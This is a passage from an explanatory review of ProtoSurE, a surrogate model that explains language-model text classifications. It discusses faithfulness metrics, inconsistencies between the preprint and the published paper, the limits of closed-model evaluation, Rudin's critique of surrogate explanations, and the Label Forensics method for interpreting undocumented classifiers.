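| Decision flip fraction (lower is better) | 0.700 | 0.722 | 11 of 12 |
| Decision flip with top sentence (higher is better) | 0.165 | 0.132 | 9 of 12 |
| Deletion correlation (higher is better) | 0.100 | 0.092 | 6 of 12 |
| Insertion correlation (higher is better) | 0.335 | 0.327 | 5 of 12 |

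ProtoSurE has the best average on every measure, but it is best in only 51 of the 72 cells. On the measure of how often one sentence flips the label, most of its lead comes from Llama-3.2-3B on film and hotel reviews, where it scores 0.187 and 0.180 and no other method scores above 0.045. Without those two cells, its average would be 0.161, compared with 0.150 for Integrated Gradients.

The averages in the paper are not all reliable. The published table lists ProtoSurE's average comprehensiveness as 0.192 and its average agreement as 87.4%, but the twelve cells average 0.175 and 89.0%. The published text gives a comprehensiveness of 0.189 over all four language models, whereas the preprint gives 0.235. Some of that difference comes from one cell, Llama-3.1-8B on encyclopedia entries, where comprehensiveness is 0.271 in the preprint and 0.191 in the published version. This change, which the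 published version doesn't mention, cuts ProtoSurE's lead over Integrated Gradients from 0.083 to 0.003.

The deletion correlations are low for every method. ProtoSurE's average is 0.100, so its ranking is a poor guide to which sentence's removal would most reduce the language model's confidence. A designer could measure this directly by removing each sentence in turn and recording the fall in confidence. For a nine-sentence review, this takes ten runs of the language model, and ranking the sentences by the result gives a perfect deletion correlation unless there are ties. A surrogate therefore needs to provide more than a ranking of sentences, and ProtoSurE also provides prototypes.

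### The closed model

Wei and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model whose internal workings are not public, on hotel reviews. They added SELF-EXP to the comparison, which asks the language model to explain its own answer. ProtoSurE did best on all six measures, but some margins were very small. Its comprehensiveness was 0.005, against 0.004 for SELF-EXP, and its sufficiency was 0.001, against 0.002 for Occlusion. Removing the top-ranked sentence changed the label in 19.7% of cases for ProtoSurE and 18.8% for SHAP. Without error bars or repeated runs, differences this small don't establish a ranking.

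All four methods also had negative deletion correlations, from −0.239 for ProtoSurE to −0.368 for Occlusion. Removing the sentences they ranked as more important tended to have less effect. A random ranking would average about zero, so all four methods did worse than chance on this measure, although ProtoSurE did better than the other three.

It is also unclear where the token attributions for GPT-4o-mini came from. A relevancy map requires the model's attention layers and gradients, which OpenAI doesn't release, and the paper's main text doesn't name a substitute. Wei and colleagues could have used SHAP or another method that needs only outputs, taken attributions from an open model, or left attributions out. Attributions from an open model would show which words influenced that model, not GPT-4o-mini. Anyone applying ProtoSurE to a closed model faces the same choice for every new text,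 because the surrogate uses attributions each time it computes a sentence embedding.

### The tests don't examine the prototypes

All six measures depend on how an explanation ranks the input sentences. None uses the training sentences displayed for the prototypes, so changing those sentences wouldn't affect the scores.

If ProtoSurE ranks sentences by their total contribution, its prototypes are also unnecessary for these scores. They combine into one vector per class, so an ordinary linear classifier with those vectors and no prototypes would give each sentence the same score as ProtoSurE does, and would have the same agreement and faithfulness. The results therefore can't be evidence that the language model recognises "Cleanliness" or "Service" as ProtoSurE does.

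Another weakness of removal tests is that their scores depend on how a model responds to incomplete texts. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), a procedure designed to exploit the measures raised the comprehensiveness of a random ranking from 0.05 to 0.65 on a task about clinical trial results, while the model's F1 score stayed at 58.2. Wei and colleagues did not use such a procedure, but the experiment shows that an explanation can score highly without being good.

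A stricter comparison would look at what influences each model's predictions as well as the predictions themselves. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) uses the term "internal fidelity" for measures that apply the same attribution method to the surrogate and the original model, then compare the results. For ProtoSurE, this could reveal that both models predict "positive" but that the surrogate relies on the room and the language model on the staff. Even a close match would show only that both models rely on similar parts of the input, not that the language model compares those parts with stored examples.

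### Should one model explain another?

Rudin (2018), who helped develop ProtoPNet, argues against this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* and prefers models that are interpretable themselves. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time, about ProtoSurE's average, is wrong 10% of the time. If it always agreed, and for the same reasons, the original would be unnecessary.

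Rudin gives the example of software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. If the software uses age and criminal history but not race, a surrogate based on race could still reproduce many of the predictions, because race is correlated with both inputs in the data. The surrogate would then explain a prediction by the defendant's race, which the software never used. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

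Wei and colleagues address this concern with distillation, which trains the surrogate on the language model's own answers, and with attributions, which point it to the words that influenced those answers. Distillation makes agreement more likely but doesn't constrain the reasons behind it. Attributions carry some information about the reasons, but only within each sentence, and they add less than one point of agreement. In the preprint, Wei and colleagues also accept that explanations may mislead if the surrogate doesn't fully match the language model, and they advise care in medicine and law.

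Because both models' labels are known, a designer can withhold the explanation whenever the labels differ. This deals with the 10% disagreement in Rudin's example, but not with texts on which the models agree for different reasons.

High agreement also makes it unclear why anyone would keep the language model. Without attributions, ProtoSurE agrees with Llama-3.1-8B on 97.5% of hotel reviews. A company could use that version as its classifier, and its similarities and class weights would then be part of the real decision. Replacement is hardest to justify where agreement is low, but the surrogate's explanations are also least trustworthy there.

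An auditor can't always replace the language model, because someone else may run it, but a surrogate can suggest patterns to look for. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) uses surrogates to look for biases and inaccuracies in what a language model has learned about medicine. The auditor can check a suspected pattern with new queries. For example, if ProtoSurE suggests that praise for cleanliness matters a great deal, the auditor can change only that praise in a set of reviews and see whether the language model's answers change. This would provide evidence about the language model's behaviour, even if its internal reasons remained unknown.

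### Asking the classifier about each sentence

*Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses representative sentences to find out what a label means when a classifier has no documentation and returns only a label, without probabilities. It interprets the label as a whole and does not explain the decision on a particular text.

Their method generates sentences instead of searching the training data:

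1. Take words from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, and have a language model write a sentence for each.
2. Submit the sentences to the classifier and group them by the label it returns.
3. Encode each sentence, add random noise to its embedding and decode the result into a new sentence. Find the largest amount of noise, α, at which a set share of these variants, such as 70%, keep the label.
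4. Score the sentences and keep the best ones for each label.

The score of sentence s, with embedding z, is

R(s) = α(s) + λ cos(z, c) + γ(1 − cos(z, c′))

where c is the centroid of the sentences with the same label, c′ is the most similar centroid of another label, and λ and γ set the balance. A high score means that the label survives rewording and that the sentence is typical of its own label but not of others. Du and colleagues also want the chosen sentences to cover a label broadly, but this formula scores each sentence separately. Several near-duplicates could all score well.

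To test the result, they generated 100 new sentences for each label of five classifiers. On average, 92.24% received the intended label. A language model then proposed short descriptions of each label, and a second model checked how many of the chosen sentences supported them. The descriptions worked well for emotions. Joy, for example, was described as "joy, cheerfulness". But legitimate messages in a spam filter were described as "brightness, cleanliness", and attempts to bypass an AI system's safety rules as "fulfillment, prerequisites". These two classifiers gave the intended label to 96.0% and 92.0% of the new sentences, so sentences can match a label reliably and still produce an almost uninformative description.

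Du and colleagues also examined an undocumented two-label classifier from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They inferred that label 0 meant negative and label 1 positive. The example sentences fit this interpretation, but without documentation there was no independent answer to check it against.

In *Label Forensics*, the classifier under investigation has labelled every sentence that the method selects, which is an advantage over ProtoSurE. In ProtoSurE, the language model labels whole texts but not the sentences displayed for prototypes. A designer could easily add this check. For example, if "Very clean bathroom" represents a prototype that counts towards "positive", the designer could have the language model label that sentence, reworded versions of it, and a contrast such as "Filthy bathroom". If the model labels them all positive, the displayed sentence is a poor guide to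 what the model responds to.
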